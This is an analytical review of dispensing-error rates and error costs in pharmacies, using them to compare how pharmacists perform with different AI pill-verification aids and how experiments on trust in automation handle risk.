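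Um and colleagues pooled 62 studies from around the world in *Dispensing error rates in pharmacy* (2023) and found an average error rate of 1.6 percent. This only weakly supports the 1.5 percent average, because 44 of the 62 studies took place in hospitals, some counted errors per dose or per patient, and the rates ranged from 0 to 33.3 percent. Both averages depend heavily on which kinds of studies researchers published, so neither is a good estimate for a particular pharmacy.

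Observation is probably the best way to estimate error rates in a community pharmacy. In *Medication Dispensing Errors in Community Pharmacies*, a US study, observers inspected 5,784 prescriptions and found 91 errors and 74 near errors. If "near error" has its usual meaning of a mistake that staff caught, 55 percent of the mistakes got through. The figure was 16 percent in North Dakota. *Evaluating the safety and efficiency of robotic dispensing systems* (Takase, Masumoto and colleagues, 2022) reports that pharmacists at a Japanese hospital caught 324 mistakes and missed 24, so 7 percent got through.

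These figures don't prove that the observed pharmacists were less careful, because observers see errors that nobody in the pharmacy notices, while logs contain only errors that somebody noticed and entered. Logs are therefore likely to understate both the base rate and the miss rate. The observers' figures may also be too low because, as Friesner and colleagues point out, people tend to work more carefully when watched.

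### What a miss costs

To estimate the cost of a miss, a pharmacy first needs to know what happens to the patients. The usual scale in the United States is an index from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP). The index doesn't include costs, so the last column of the table adds the main costs each category would bring.

| Category | What happened | Main costs |
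|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have led to an error | None yet |
| B | An error did not reach the patient | Staff time |
| C | An error reached the patient but did no harm | Replacement |
| D | The patient needed monitoring or treatment to rule out or prevent harm | Tests, clinic visit |
| E | Temporary harm that needed treatment | Treatment, lost work |
| F | Temporary harm with a new or longer hospital stay | Hospital care |
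| G | Permanent harm | Long-term care, lost earnings |
| H | The patient needed intervention to stay alive | Emergency care |
| I | Death | Loss of life |

The letters are categories, so a pharmacy can't average them without first assigning a cost to each. They also record what happened to the patient, which depends partly on luck. The same mistake is a C if the patient notices the odd-looking tablets in time, and an F if the patient takes them for a month and is hospitalized as a result. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority warns that patients may use the wrong drug or dose for a significant period, so an incorrect 90-day supply will often do more harm than an incorrect 7-day supply.

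There is little evidence on how often errors fall into the worse categories. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices Canada examined 185 incidents involving central fill pharmacies, which fill prescriptions for other pharmacies to hand out. Only 2 percent of the incidents harmed patients, and the harm was always mild, according to Canadian Healthcare Network's *Missing medication, dosing errors and more*. But the 185 include near misses, so the share causing harm must be higher among errors that reached patients. A sample of this size would also probably contain no deaths even if one incident in 1,000 were fatal.

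Liability figures are easy to misuse, even though they look more solid. Lester and colleagues cite an average paid claim of nearly $125,000 for wrong-drug and wrong-dose errors. That average includes only errors that someone noticed and that led to a paid claim, so an error that costs $20 to put right will almost never appear in it. If 1 in 10,000 errors that reach patients led to a payment of this size, claims would add about $12.50 to the average cost of such an error.

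Treating $125,000 as the cost of every error gives an absurd total. Campbell and colleagues report that US community settings dispensed 3.6 billion prescriptions in 2005. At an error rate of 1.5 percent, that would be 54 million errors costing $6.75 trillion, or about half of US GDP that year.

A claim also overlaps with the other costs. If a payment covers the patient's hospital bill, adding both counts the bill twice. If the total includes everyone's losses, the payment only moves a loss from the patient to an insurer, so the legal expenses are the only new cost.

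Dividing a worldwide total by the number of errors doesn't work either. Zheng and colleagues cite a cost of up to $42 billion a year for medication errors worldwide, next to the 1.5 percent rate for dispensing errors. Dividing $42 billion by the 54 million errors above gives $778 each, but this divides a worldwide cost by an American count of errors. The term "medication error" also covers much more than dispensing. *Medication errors in community pharmacies*, a systematic review, includes errors in prescribing, transcribing, administering and monitoring too. Even with a worldwide count of dispensing errors, the division would work only if we knew how much of the cost came from dispensing.

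### What a false alarm costs

Measurements of related tasks give some idea of how much time a false alarm takes. Takase and colleagues timed pharmacists preparing and dispensing prescriptions by hand. The median was 60 seconds, and the middle half of the prescriptions took between 26 and 176 seconds. After the hospital introduced a robotic system and support staff took over some of the work, the pharmacists' median fell to 23 seconds. These are not rechecking times, but a pharmacist who refills a bottle after a false alarm repeats much of the same work. Logging the event in a reporting system like the one in North Dakota would take about another 30 seconds.

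At an assumed $1 a minute for the pharmacist's time, a quick second look costs perhaps 50 cents. Refilling and logging cost about $1.50 to $3.50 if the refill takes one to three minutes. A customer may also have to wait or make a second trip.

Interruption and fatigue also make errors harder to catch, and this cost is harder to estimate. Suppose one false alarm in 1,000 distracts a pharmacist into passing a wrong bottle that they would otherwise have caught. If a miss costs $420, this adds 42 cents to the cost of every false alarm. The 1 in 1,000 is a guess, but the example shows that raising the cost of a miss also raises the cost of a false alarm.

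### An estimate for 10,000 bottles

The following estimate is for a pharmacy where a pharmacist checks every bottle for the wrong drug or strength.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottles filled wrongly | 0.08% | 0.25% | 1.2% | Measured, with one assumption in the high value |
| Wrong bottles that pass the check | 4% | 16% | 55% | Measured |
| Patients harmed, among those who get a wrong bottle | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | Assumed |
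| Average loss per harmed patient | $2,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 | Assumed |
| Right bottles rejected | 0.5% | 1% | 4% | Assumed |
| Cost of a false alarm | $1 | $5 | $25 | Assumed, guided by measured times |

In the first two rows, the low values come from the Japanese hospital, where staff recorded 127 wrong drugs and strengths in 158,548 orders, 5 of which got through. The middle values come from North Dakota and the high ones from the US observers. About 42 percent of the errors those observers found involved the bottle's contents, and the 1.2 percent is based on the assumption that the same share of near errors did. The middle and high values for passing the check cover all kinds of mistakes, so they may not be accurate for wrong pills.

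The average losses are based on 1,000 hypothetical harmed patients. In each version, 900 need $500 of care and most of the rest need a $15,000 hospital stay. Any others die or suffer permanent injury, at a loss of $6 million each. With no such cases, the average loss is about $2,000. Three cases raise it to about $20,000, and 33 raise it to about $200,000.

Every wrong bottle that reaches a patient also needs a $20 replacement. With the middle values, staff fill 25 bottles wrongly and the pharmacist misses 4 of them. Each miss costs $20 + 0.02 × $20,000 = $420, so the 4 misses cost $1,680. About 100 false alarms cost another $500. The total is roughly $2,180, or 22 cents a bottle.

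The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values.

| Input changed | Total at low value | Total at high value |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per harmed patient | $740 | $16,580 |
| Patients harmed | $980 | $8,580 |
| Bottles filled wrongly | $1,040 | $8,560 |
| Wrong bottles that pass the check | $920 | $6,270 |
| Cost of a false alarm | $1,780 | $4,170 |
| Right bottles rejected | $1,930 | $3,680 |

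The average loss per harmed patient affects the total most, partly because its assumed range is wide. Almost all of that range comes from the share of harmed patients who die or suffer permanent injury, which no single pharmacy could determine from its own records. At the middle values, a pharmacy would harm one patient per 125,000 bottles filled and would have to fill about 42 million bottles to expect one death or permanent injury.

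Changing one input at a time also hides a connection between the base rate and the miss rate. Both estimates depend on how hard someone looked for errors, so if a pharmacy trusts the observers, it should use their figures for both. With those figures, 66 wrong bottles get through and the total is about $28,200, higher than any total in the table. But if observers also find more trivial errors than logs do, the chance of harm per error should be lower, and so would the true total. Ideally, the error rate and the harm rate would come from the same study.

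The pharmacy may not need an exact total to choose between a person and a machine. At the middle values, a missed wrong bottle costs $420 and a false rejection costs $5, a ratio of 84. The invented person compared earlier misses 10 percent of wrong bottles and falsely rejects 1 percent of right ones, while the machine misses 3 percent and falsely rejects 4 percent. If 0.25 percent of bottles are wrong, the break-even cost ratio is 171, so the person is cheaper. If 1.2 percent are wrong, the break-even ratio is 35, so the machine is cheaper. The choice changes at a base rate of about 0.5 percent, so a pharmacy that relies on staff logs would choose the person and one that relies on the observers would choose the machine.

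### Which pills were mixed up

The $420 is an average over all wrong bottles, and some mix-ups are far more dangerous than others. Lester and colleagues trained their program to identify a pill's National Drug Code, which specifies the maker as well as the ingredient and strength, so confusing two makers' versions of the same tablet counts as an error, just as confusing two different drugs does. A patient who gets the other maker's version still takes the right medicine, so injury is unlikely, though the pharmacy may have a billing problem and the unfamiliar tablet may worry the patient.

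Lester and colleagues analyzed 536 pictures that the program had misidentified. In 101 of them, it chose a pill with the same color, shape and maker and a similar imprint, usually the same drug in a different strength. For example, one maker's 30 mg and 40 mg paroxetine tablets are both round and blue, one imprinted N3 and the other N4. A patient who gets the 40 mg tablet instead of the 30 mg takes a third more than the doctor ordered. In a more worrying case, the program identified 21 of 31 pictures of amiodarone, which controls heart rhythm, as allopurinol, a gout drug.

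The consequences of that confusion depend on the prescription. If a patient needs amiodarone and the bottle holds amiodarone, a program that identifies the pills as allopurinol will raise a false alarm. If a patient needs allopurinol but the bottle holds amiodarone, the same misidentification makes the pills appear to match. The program then approves the bottle, and a patient with gout receives a heart drug instead of the gout drug. The false alarm might cost a few dollars, while the missed error might put the patient in the hospital.

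Suppose a miss costs $10 when the bottle holds another manufacturer's version of the drug, $200 when it holds the wrong strength and $2,000 when it holds a different drug. Two checkers each make 10 misses. The first passes eight bottles with another manufacturer's version, one with the wrong strength and one with a different drug, for a total cost of $2,280. The second passes one with another manufacturer's version, one with the wrong strength and eight with a different drug, for a total cost of $16,210.

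The figures from the Japanese hospital show a similar difference between kinds of error. After the hospital introduced the robotic system and support staff, the rate of mistakes that pharmacists caught fell by 78 percent. The rate of wrong drugs and wrong strengths fell by 99 percent, from 122 in 158,548 orders to 1 in 114,111. Most of the 50 mistakes that remained were wrong quantities. Looking only at the total would therefore underestimate the drop in the most dangerous mistakes. Other changes at the hospital may have contributed to these declines.

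## What pharmacy experiments can conclude without error costs

Researchers at the University of Michigan developed the checkbox aid, tested it on licensed pharmacists, and studied a similar situation using students and a puzzle. In their experiments on image rotation (2023) and pill verification (2025 and 2026), participants lost no more by passing a wrong item than by rejecting a right one. The results show a lot about how people use an aid, but whether they show which aid is safer depends on what "safer" means and, in most cases, on error costs that nobody measured.

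### Equal points for rotated shapes

A pharmacist who has put the wrong pills in a bottle usually believes they are the right ones. If a program then misreads the pills as the prescribed drug, it confirms that belief. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, call this "incorrect reassurance". If the program instead misreads the pills as a third drug, the pharmacist still gets a useful warning that they don't match the prescription.

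To compare the two cases, they gave 35 students 60 puzzles each. A student saw a picture of a three-dimensional object and had to find the same object, rotated, among five other pictures. A program then displayed its prediction of which object the student had picked, and the student pressed either "I was right" or "I was wrong". Both the first choice and the second earned two points if right and lost two if wrong. A good performance could earn a bonus of up to $10.

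Students who had picked the wrong picture admitted the mistake 62.7 percent of the time when the program misread the picture but still showed a mismatch. When the program reassured them, they admitted it only 24.2 percent of the time and decided about a second and a half faster. Their trust in the program also fell further after reassurance, but the size of the difference is unclear because the text gives 8.98 points, while the averages in the table differ by 6.2.

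Reassurance misled these students, whatever the error costs, but the scoring does affect whether they were unwise to accept it. The program confirmed 80 percent of right picks and 10 percent of wrong ones, so even a student who had guessed at random among the five pictures would have only a one-in-three chance of being wrong once the program confirmed the guess. With equal points, the best response is then to press "I was right". If passing a wrong answer had been 84 times as bad as rejecting a right one, as in the middle estimate for a pharmacy, the student should have rejected the answer whenever the chance of error was above 1 in 85. So the students who went along with the program may have been choosing well under the experiment's scoring, and the 24.2 percent is a poor guide to what a pharmacist would do with a real patient.

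In *Beyond Binary Decisions*, Kim, Lester and Yang (2025) also studied how the type of AI error affects trust and performance. In their 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues list it among earlier tests that relied mainly on simplified tasks and non-expert participants. Testing pharmacists removes the second limitation.

### One experiment in three papers

Three papers from 2025 report on pharmacists using the checkbox aid. One is the trust study by Kim and colleagues. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) covers decisions, and *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) covers eye movements.

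The same 30 pharmacists took part in the research behind all three papers, so a review that treated the papers as independent evidence would count each pharmacist three times. The decision paper refers readers to the trust paper for its trust results, and both give the same ethics-board number. The eye-movement paper gives a trial registration number, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Preventing Medication Dispensing Errors in Pharmacy Practice with Interpretable Machine Intelligence* lists under that same ethics number.

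Fifteen of the pharmacists saw only the four checkboxes (the plain aid). The other 15 also saw a histogram of the program's 50 predictions for the same picture. A tall green peak meant the program was confident, and a flat, spread-out shape meant it was not. Every pharmacist checked 100 bottles with an aid and another 100 without one. After each aided decision, they learned from a message whether they had been right. Everyone who finished received $150, however many errors they had made.

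The papers report the aid's accuracy as 79 percent in one place and 82 percent in another because the first figure counts correct identifications and the second counts correct advice. The program misidentified the pills in 21 of the 100 pictures, but in three of those it mistook one wrong drug for another wrong drug and so correctly recommended rejecting the bottle.

Pharmacists who saw the histogram ended the experiment trusting the aid more than those who didn't. Kim and colleagues report a P value of .04 for this difference, which matches a one-sided test. The two-sided test described in their abstract would give about .07, so the evidence is weaker than the reported value suggests. With the histogram, trust rose more when the aid accepted a right bottle and fell more when it accepted a wrong one. When the aid correctly rejected a wrong bottle, trust rose among pharmacists with the plain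 aid but, oddly, fell among those with the histogram.

The eye-tracking data show that pharmacists did use the advice. Tsai and colleagues found that when the aid had a display, 19 to 26 percent of the pharmacists' fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) were on it. But the aid did not reduce how often they looked at the picture of the filled bottle. Bad advice and the histogram each made them look at the original pictures for longer.

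That last result is hard to reconcile with the decision paper, in which pharmacists with the histogram decided faster than those with the plain aid in all four situations, by a quarter of a second to nearly two seconds. Tsai and colleagues removed outlying eye-tracking data, which left 1,391 of the 1,500 trials with the histogram and 1,365 of the 1,500 with the plain aid. The two analyses therefore use slightly different sets of trials, which may explain part of the conflict.

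### Misses and false alarms with each aid

Pharmacists made the right decision 94.2 percent of the time with the plain aid, 93.1 percent with the histogram and 91.3 percent without help. By accuracy alone, the plain aid is best.

Lester and colleagues also give the percentage of correct decisions in each of the four situations. Multiplying these percentages by the number of decisions gives the reconstructed counts in the table. From these counts, the plain aid's accuracy is 94.3 percent rather than the reported 94.2, a difference of one decision in 1,500.

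| What the aid recommended | Decisions with each aid | Pharmacists' errors, plain aid | Pharmacists' errors, histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a wrong bottle | 330 | 27 misses (8.2%) | 13 misses (3.9%) |
| Accept a wrong bottle | 30 | 7 misses (23.3%) | 5 misses (16.7%) |
| Accept a right bottle | 900 | 7 false alarms (0.8%) | 53 false alarms (5.9%) |
| Reject a right bottle | 240 | 45 false alarms (18.8%) | 33 false alarms (13.8%) |
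| Total | 1,500 | 34 misses, 52 false alarms | 18 misses, 86 false alarms |

Pharmacists with the plain aid made fewer errors in total than those who saw the histogram, 86 against 104, but they accepted almost twice as many wrong bottles. The histogram group's extra false alarms were on bottles that the aid had correctly accepted. That group rejected 53 of these, compared with 7 for the plain-aid group.

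Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram made pharmacists more cautious by reminding them that the aid could be wrong. They add that pharmacists with the histogram were more likely to reject a bottle whatever the aid advised. That holds in three of the four situations, but when the aid advised rejecting a correct bottle, pharmacists with the histogram rejected it less often than the others did.

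Caution seems to explain most of the difference between the two aids. In the bell-curve model, the totals fit a sensitivity of 3.1 with the histogram, 3.0 with the plain aid and 2.5 without help. Both aids improved pharmacists' ability to tell right pills from wrong ones by about the same amount, but the histogram also made pharmacists want more evidence before they accepted a bottle. The experiment can't rule out that an instruction to reject when in doubt would have had the same effect.

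The counts also show how many wrong bottles would have reached patients, which can't be determined from the aid's errors alone. If all 15 pharmacists had followed every recommendation, they would have passed 30 wrong bottles and rejected 240 right ones. With the histogram, they passed fewer wrong bottles and rejected fewer right ones. With the plain aid, they avoided most of the false alarms but passed 34 wrong bottles, slightly more than if they had followed every recommendation. They caught 23 of the 30 wrong bottles that the aid had accepted but passed 27 that it had correctly rejected. The difference of four bottles could easily be chance, but these data show no sign that adding a pharmacist's judgment to the plain aid reduced the number of wrong bottles going out.

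### The break-even cost ratio

The histogram led to 16 fewer misses and 34 more false alarms than the plain aid. The break-even cost ratio is therefore 34/16, or about 2.1. If a miss is more than 2.1 times as costly as a false alarm, the histogram has the lower expected cost for this set of bottles. Very few people would say that giving a patient the wrong drug is less than twice as bad as rechecking a bottle, so the choice looks easy at this point.

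The choice is harder at the lower base rates of a working pharmacy. The second column of the next table keeps the pharmacists' measured error rates and changes only the base rate. These figures are calculated from the published percentages, and Lester and colleagues do not report them.

| Bottles filled wrongly | Break-even ratio, aid as tested | Break-even ratio, aid with 1.54% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
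| 24% (the experiment) | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 1.5% | 44 | 73 |
| 1.2% | 55 | 92 |
| 0.25% | 268 | 445 |

Lester and colleagues cite a dispensing error rate of 1.5 percent. The high and middle estimates of how often staff fill bottles wrongly are 1.2 and 0.25 percent. If a miss costs 84 times as much as a false alarm, the histogram has a lower expected cost than the plain aid when the base rate is above about 0.8 percent. The histogram is therefore the better choice at 1.2 or 1.5 percent, and the plain aid is better at 0.25 percent.

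The third column also uses the program's usual accuracy of 98.46 percent. If the program misidentified only 1.54 percent of right bottles, and each of those mistakes produced a false alarm, pharmacists would face far fewer false alarms. That helps the plain aid more, because its users were more likely to go along with a false alarm. The histogram's main weakness would remain, since its users rejected many right bottles that the aid had accepted, and nearly all bottles in a pharmacy are right ones that the aid accepts. The break-even ratios rise by about two-thirds, and the plain aid now has the lower error cost at a base rate of 1.2 percent.

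Lester and colleagues report that the average community pharmacy dispensed about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022. If 0.25 percent of these were wrong and the program had its usual accuracy, pharmacists with the histogram would reject about 73 correct bottles a week, compared with 13 for those with the plain aid. In return, they would catch one more wrong bottle roughly every seven weeks. Some pharmacists would think this worthwhile and others would not.

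The answer also depends on what a false alarm involves. In the experiment, it was a single click. If a pharmacist could settle most false alarms with a second look costing 50 cents, a $420 miss would cost 840 times as much, and the histogram would be cheaper in every row of the table. If each false alarm meant refilling the bottle at $5, a miss would again cost 84 times as much. The time saved on each decision matters less. Saving two seconds a bottle is worth about 3 cents at $1 a minute, while three extra false alarms per 100 bottles cost 15 cents a bottle at $5 each.

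### How firm the counts are

All these ratios depend on a difference of 16 misses. If every decision were independent, a rough 95 percent interval for the difference in miss rates would be 0.7 to 8.2 percentage points. With the false-alarm rates held fixed, the break-even ratio could then range from about 1.2 to 14 in the experiment, and from about 145 to more than 1,700 at a base rate of 0.25 percent.

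The decisions were not independent, however. Fifteen people made all the decisions with each aid, so one careless pharmacist could account for several misses. Everyone also saw the same 24 wrong bottles. An interval that accounted for this would be wider and might include zero. In that case the plain aid could be better however serious a miss is, because it had fewer false alarms.

The evidence is weakest for cases in which the aid advised accepting a wrong bottle. Lester and colleagues say the histogram acted as a safeguard in these cases, since pharmacists rejected 83.3 percent of the bottles with it and 76.7 percent with the plain aid. Each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so these percentages represent 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30. A rough interval for the difference runs from 14 percentage points in favor of the plain aid to 27 in favor of the histogram. Everyone also saw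 the same two bottles, so another pair of pills might have given a different result even if thousands of pharmacists had taken part.

Leaving out those two bottles would only raise the break-even ratio from 2.1 to 2.4. Most of the histogram's advantage came from bottles that the aid had correctly rejected. For those bottles, the histogram seems to have helped by discouraging pharmacists from overruling good advice, which doesn't protect them against bad advice.

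The two groups may also have differed from the start. The pharmacists with the histogram averaged 36 years old and the others 43. Only one of the 15 with the histogram had worked for more than 20 years, compared with five of the others. Lester and colleagues report the unaided results for all 30 pharmacists together. Splitting them by group would show whether the histogram group was quicker to reject bottles before seeing a histogram.

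Comparing the aids with no help has another weakness, which Lester and colleagues acknowledge. The unaided block used different pictures, and if those pictures were harder, both aids would look more helpful than they are.

### Making rare errors common

Raising the base rate of errors and lowering the aid's accuracy made the visits much shorter. If 1.5 percent of bottles were wrong and the program missed 1.54 percent of those, a pharmacist would have to check about 8,700 bottles to see the program miss two. At five or six seconds a bottle, that would take at least 12 hours without a break. The actual visits took about an hour. Tsai and colleagues add that the aid's 79 percent reliability is still above the 70 percent at which, according to earlier research, an imperfect aid is better than none.

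This design is sensible for studying how people react to each kind of advice. But the accuracy figures of 94.2 and 93.1 percent combine all four situations, so they depend on how often the experimenter chose to present each one. A different mixture would give different totals and could reverse their order. For example, the plain aid's lead in accuracy would have been larger if the aid had never wrongly rejected a right bottle.

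Reweighting the situations, as the table of break-even ratios does, corrects for how often each one occurs but not for any change in behavior. People who almost never see a wrong bottle may look less carefully and miss a larger share of them. If that doubled the miss rate with both aids, the gap between the two rates would double too, and every break-even ratio would fall by half. Pharmacists might also react differently to a false alarm if they saw one a day instead of 16 in 100 bottles. Kim and colleagues (2026) similarly note that errors may be more noticeable and unexpected when an aid is usually right.

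### Advice that comes after the decision

That paper reports a separate experiment with 50 pharmacists. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, which lists the trial under the same title as the earlier one, it excluded people who had taken part in previous waves, so these participants were new. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles without help and 100 with the checkboxes visible from the start. For another 100 bottles, the program gave no help until the pharmacist had decided. If its result differed from the pharmacist's decision, it displayed the checkboxes and prompted the pharmacist to confirm or change the decision.

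After every aided bottle, pharmacists rated their trust from 0 to 100. The average change in trust was 15.8 points when the program interrupted, 6.1 when its advice was visible from the start, and 2.8 when it stayed silent. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that interruptions caused by disagreement may strongly influence trust.

A simpler explanation is that pharmacists were usually right, so when the program disagreed with them, it was usually wrong. It was wrong in 837 of the 1,031 trials in which it interrupted and 51 of the 3,743 in which it did not. Across both kinds of aid, trust changed by an average of 3.0 points after a correct identification and 15.8 after an incorrect one. Weighting these averages by how often the program was right or wrong predicts a change of about 13 points with an interruption and 3 without, even if interrupting had no effect of its own. Kim and colleagues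 call the comparison exploratory because the pharmacists' decisions determined when the program interrupted.

Lowering the program's accuracy for the experiment also affected how often it was wrong when it disagreed with pharmacists. It was wrong in about 81 percent of all disagreements. Pharmacists initially rejected about 3.5 percent of the right bottles that the program had identified correctly. If the program had worked at its usual 98.5 percent accuracy, and its errors were independent of the pharmacists', it would have been wrong in only about 30 percent of the disagreements over right bottles. A pharmacist who learned to resent the interruptions in the experiment might find them useful at work.

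Kim and colleagues also compare trust after different types of error, but the table behind that comparison conflicts with their description of the experiment. They say that each block of 100 bottles included 19 wrong bottles that the program identified correctly. Fifty pharmacists could have produced at most 950 such observations with the advice visible from the start, but the table lists 1,088. The counts would roughly fit the earlier experiment's design, with 22 such bottles and 2 misses, if the rows for misses and false alarms had been swapped. They don't report such a swap. Until someone corrects the table or the description, nobody can safely use the table to judge whether a miss or a false alarm damages trust more. The averages for correct and incorrect identifications are safer to use, because swapping the two error rows wouldn't change them.

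### Conclusions that need a cost and conclusions that do not

Several findings from these experiments hold without error costs because they describe only what people did or felt. People lose more trust when the aid errs than they gain when it succeeds. Students rarely admitted a mistake that a program had confirmed. Pharmacists with the histogram rejected more of the correct bottles that the aid had accepted.

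Some comparisons between aids don't need error costs either. Pharmacists with the plain aid had a lower miss rate than pharmacists without help (9.4 percent against 18.8) and a lower false-alarm rate (4.6 percent against 5.4). Leaving aside the different pictures and the price of the software, the plain aid is better than no aid at any cost ratio. The histogram reduced misses further but produced more false alarms than no help, so its advantage depends on error costs. At a base rate of 0.25 percent, it has a lower expected error cost than unaided checking only if a miss costs more than about 62 times as much as a false alarm.

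Neither trust scores nor compliance rates measure the harm that errors cause to patients. The pharmacists with the histogram reported higher trust at the end, but they followed the aid's recommendation on about 80 percent of bottles, compared with 83 percent for the others. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) criticizes research on clinical decision aids for concentrating on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance. It objects that these measures all apply to a user who accepts or rejects an AI output while making the same decision the AI was built to make. That description fits checking pills better than it fits most of medicine, since a pharmacist does accept or reject a bottle. But even here, none of the four measures records what happens to the patient.

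Lester and colleagues conclude that improved patient safety offsets the possible extra work caused by the histogram's false alarms. If improved safety means passing a smaller share of the wrong bottles, which is probably what they meant, the counts support the improvement without any error costs, subject to the doubts about having 15 pharmacists with each aid. But the claim that this gain offsets the extra work compares two quantities, and they assign a value to neither. At the experiment's base rate, the claim is almost certainly right. At a base rate of 0.25 percent, it holds only if a miss is at least 268 times as costly as a false alarm, and they give no reason to think it is.

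Under Sheridan's definition of risk, the experiment measures part of the probability and none of the costs. Without the costs, we cannot rank the two aids by risk, because each leads to fewer errors of one kind and more of the other. Counting only misses doesn't avoid the problem, because false alarms can also harm patients by delaying a drug or distracting a pharmacist from the next bottle.

Setting the aid's alert threshold is harder still. Kim and colleagues advise leaning toward flagging but don't say how far. Choosing a threshold would require a cost ratio and some knowledge of how pharmacists respond at several settings, and the 2025 experiment tested only one setting.

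The pharmacists' decisions alone don't determine their cost ratio, because the bell-curve model gives one only for an assumed base rate. If the pharmacists had adjusted to 24 percent of bottles being wrong, those with the histogram behaved as though a miss were about 4 times as bad as a false alarm, and those with the plain aid as though it were about twice as bad. If they had kept the habits of a pharmacy where 1.2 percent of bottles are wrong, the same decisions imply ratios of about 113 and 47, and the data fit both assumptions equally well.

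The researchers' trial protocol, *Preventing medication dispensing errors in pharmacy practice with interpretable machine intelligence* (2025), cites the liability figure of nearly $125,000 as a cost of errors, but the published papers don't use it to compare the aids.

Alsayed (2026) argues in *When AI Gets it Wrong* that overall accuracy hides how severe an AI's errors are in decisions about medication. The argument is sound, but the paper's simulation adds little support. Alsayed, who founded an AI assurance company, invented a handful of cases and the AI's answers to them, so missed dangers were the most common type of error only because he included more of them. The pharmacists' data are better evidence because they come from real decisions and the preferred aid changes with the cost ratio.

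### The case for leaving costs out

Experimenters have good reasons to leave out error costs. Any penalty they assigned to an error would have been partly arbitrary and would probably have changed how people behaved. If a miss had lost a pharmacist 10 points and a false alarm 1, the results would describe behavior under that scoring. Another laboratory that deducted 50 points for a miss might have found different error rates, and it would be hard to tell whether the aid or the scoring was responsible. Without costs, researchers can change one thing at a time, such as whether a histogram appears on the screen.

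This argument is strongest when both groups face the same conditions and the question is whether the display changes behavior at all. It is weaker when the question is how much behavior changes, because participants still have costs in mind when the experiment states none. A hospital pharmacist may treat every wrong bottle as a potential death, while someone else may treat the task as a picture quiz. Each participant then sets their own cost ratio, and the experimenter doesn't know what it is.

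A second argument is that costs differ from place to place. A wrong bottle matters more in a cancer clinic than in a shop selling mild antacids, and the cost of a false alarm depends on how busy the staff are. If researchers had built $420 and $5 into their results, a pharmacy with other figures would have had to remove them. Publishing the errors in every situation lets readers apply their own costs. Lester and colleagues did publish them, so readers can calculate a break-even ratio from their paper. They could not have done so from an article that reported only 94.2 and 93.1 percent.

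For that to work, the figures have to be complete and consistent, and the mismatched table in the 2026 paper shows that they may not be. Results for each pharmacist would also let readers calculate a proper interval, and a list of the drugs in each wrong bottle would let them estimate the cost of each miss. In the 2026 experiment, 93 percent of the program's misidentifications confused pills of the same color and shape, but a reader who doesn't know which drugs they were can apply only one average cost to every miss.

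Researchers could easily report the break-even ratio at several base rates beside the accuracy figures, without assuming a particular cost for either error. A pharmacy manager would then see that the choice between the two aids depends on whether a miss is worse than a few hundred false alarms, and could look for evidence on that.

Readers can't afterward change the conditions under which the pharmacists made their decisions. If people check more carefully when a miss is expensive, error rates depend on the costs, and the counts of 34 and 18 misses would change. A reader who multiplies those counts by $420 assumes that pharmacists who risked nothing would have made the same decisions if each miss had cost someone $420.

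## How people respond when errors have consequences

Experiments on other tasks give some evidence on whether people behave differently when errors have consequences. Researchers have threatened people with extra work, put them in simulated traffic and shown them errors that could have killed someone. They usually call this variable "risk", although few of them mean probability multiplied by consequence.

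### Calculated risk and perceived risk

Sheridan's risk is a figure an analyst calculates from the probabilities and consequences of errors. Perceived risk is a person's own sense of what could go wrong and how bad it would be, and it can rise while the calculated figure stays the same. Researchers usually measure perceived risk with a questionnaire.

Other definitions of risk are based on uncertainty. *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk* (Sato, Yamani and colleagues, 2019) uses Sitkin and Pablo's definition of risk as the degree of uncertainty about whether a decision will have significant or disappointing outcomes. *Error Type, Risk, Performance, and Trust* (Zhao, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a person's subjective uncertainty about a situation and doesn't mention cost.

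These definitions can rank the same two bottles differently. Suppose dispensing a wrong bottle costs $420. By Sheridan's definition, accepting a bottle with a 50 percent chance of being wrong carries a risk of $210, and accepting one with a 99 percent chance carries a risk of about $416. But the first bottle is more uncertain, because the pharmacist can be almost sure that the second is wrong. Uncertainty alone also doesn't distinguish a mild antacid from a heart drug if each bottle has a 2 percent chance of being wrong.

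Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker (2022), in *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust*, argue that researchers who study trust in automation should build risk into their experiments. They reviewed the founding theories of trust and concluded that people need trust only when risk exists or when they think it does. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, similarly distinguish trust from confidence, since someone with little to lose may be confident in an AI without trusting it. By that standard, the trust ratings from the pharmacists who tested the checkbox aid may be closer to ratings of confidence, because the pharmacists' errors had no consequences for them.

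Stuck and colleagues, drawing on the limited research on automation, report that people behave differently toward a machine when risk is present. People's behavior also varies with perceived situational risk, roughly the danger they see in the circumstances. Perceived relational risk, the danger they see in depending on the particular machine, has a strong negative relationship with trust.

The relational finding may be less informative than it sounds, because a pharmacist who expects the aid to fail will probably report both high relational risk and low trust, which are nearly the same belief. Situational risk matters more for a pharmacy's cost calculation, because much of the danger there comes from the drug in the bottle.

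### A threat of extra work

Sato and colleagues tested 40 people from a university community in a simple flight simulator. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle inside a square while watching four engine gauges with help from a warning light. In each 20-minute block, the light came on 20 times, and 14 of those warnings were true. It never missed a fault. The researchers told one group that poor performance would mean repeating the experiment, but they never carried out the threat.

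The threat made people feel more at risk. On a scale from 5 to 60, perceived risk averaged 44.4 in the threatened group and 30.0 in the other, with two people excluded from the analysis because of eye-tracker problems. But the true probability of a repeat was zero in both groups, so the threat added no risk by Sheridan's definition.

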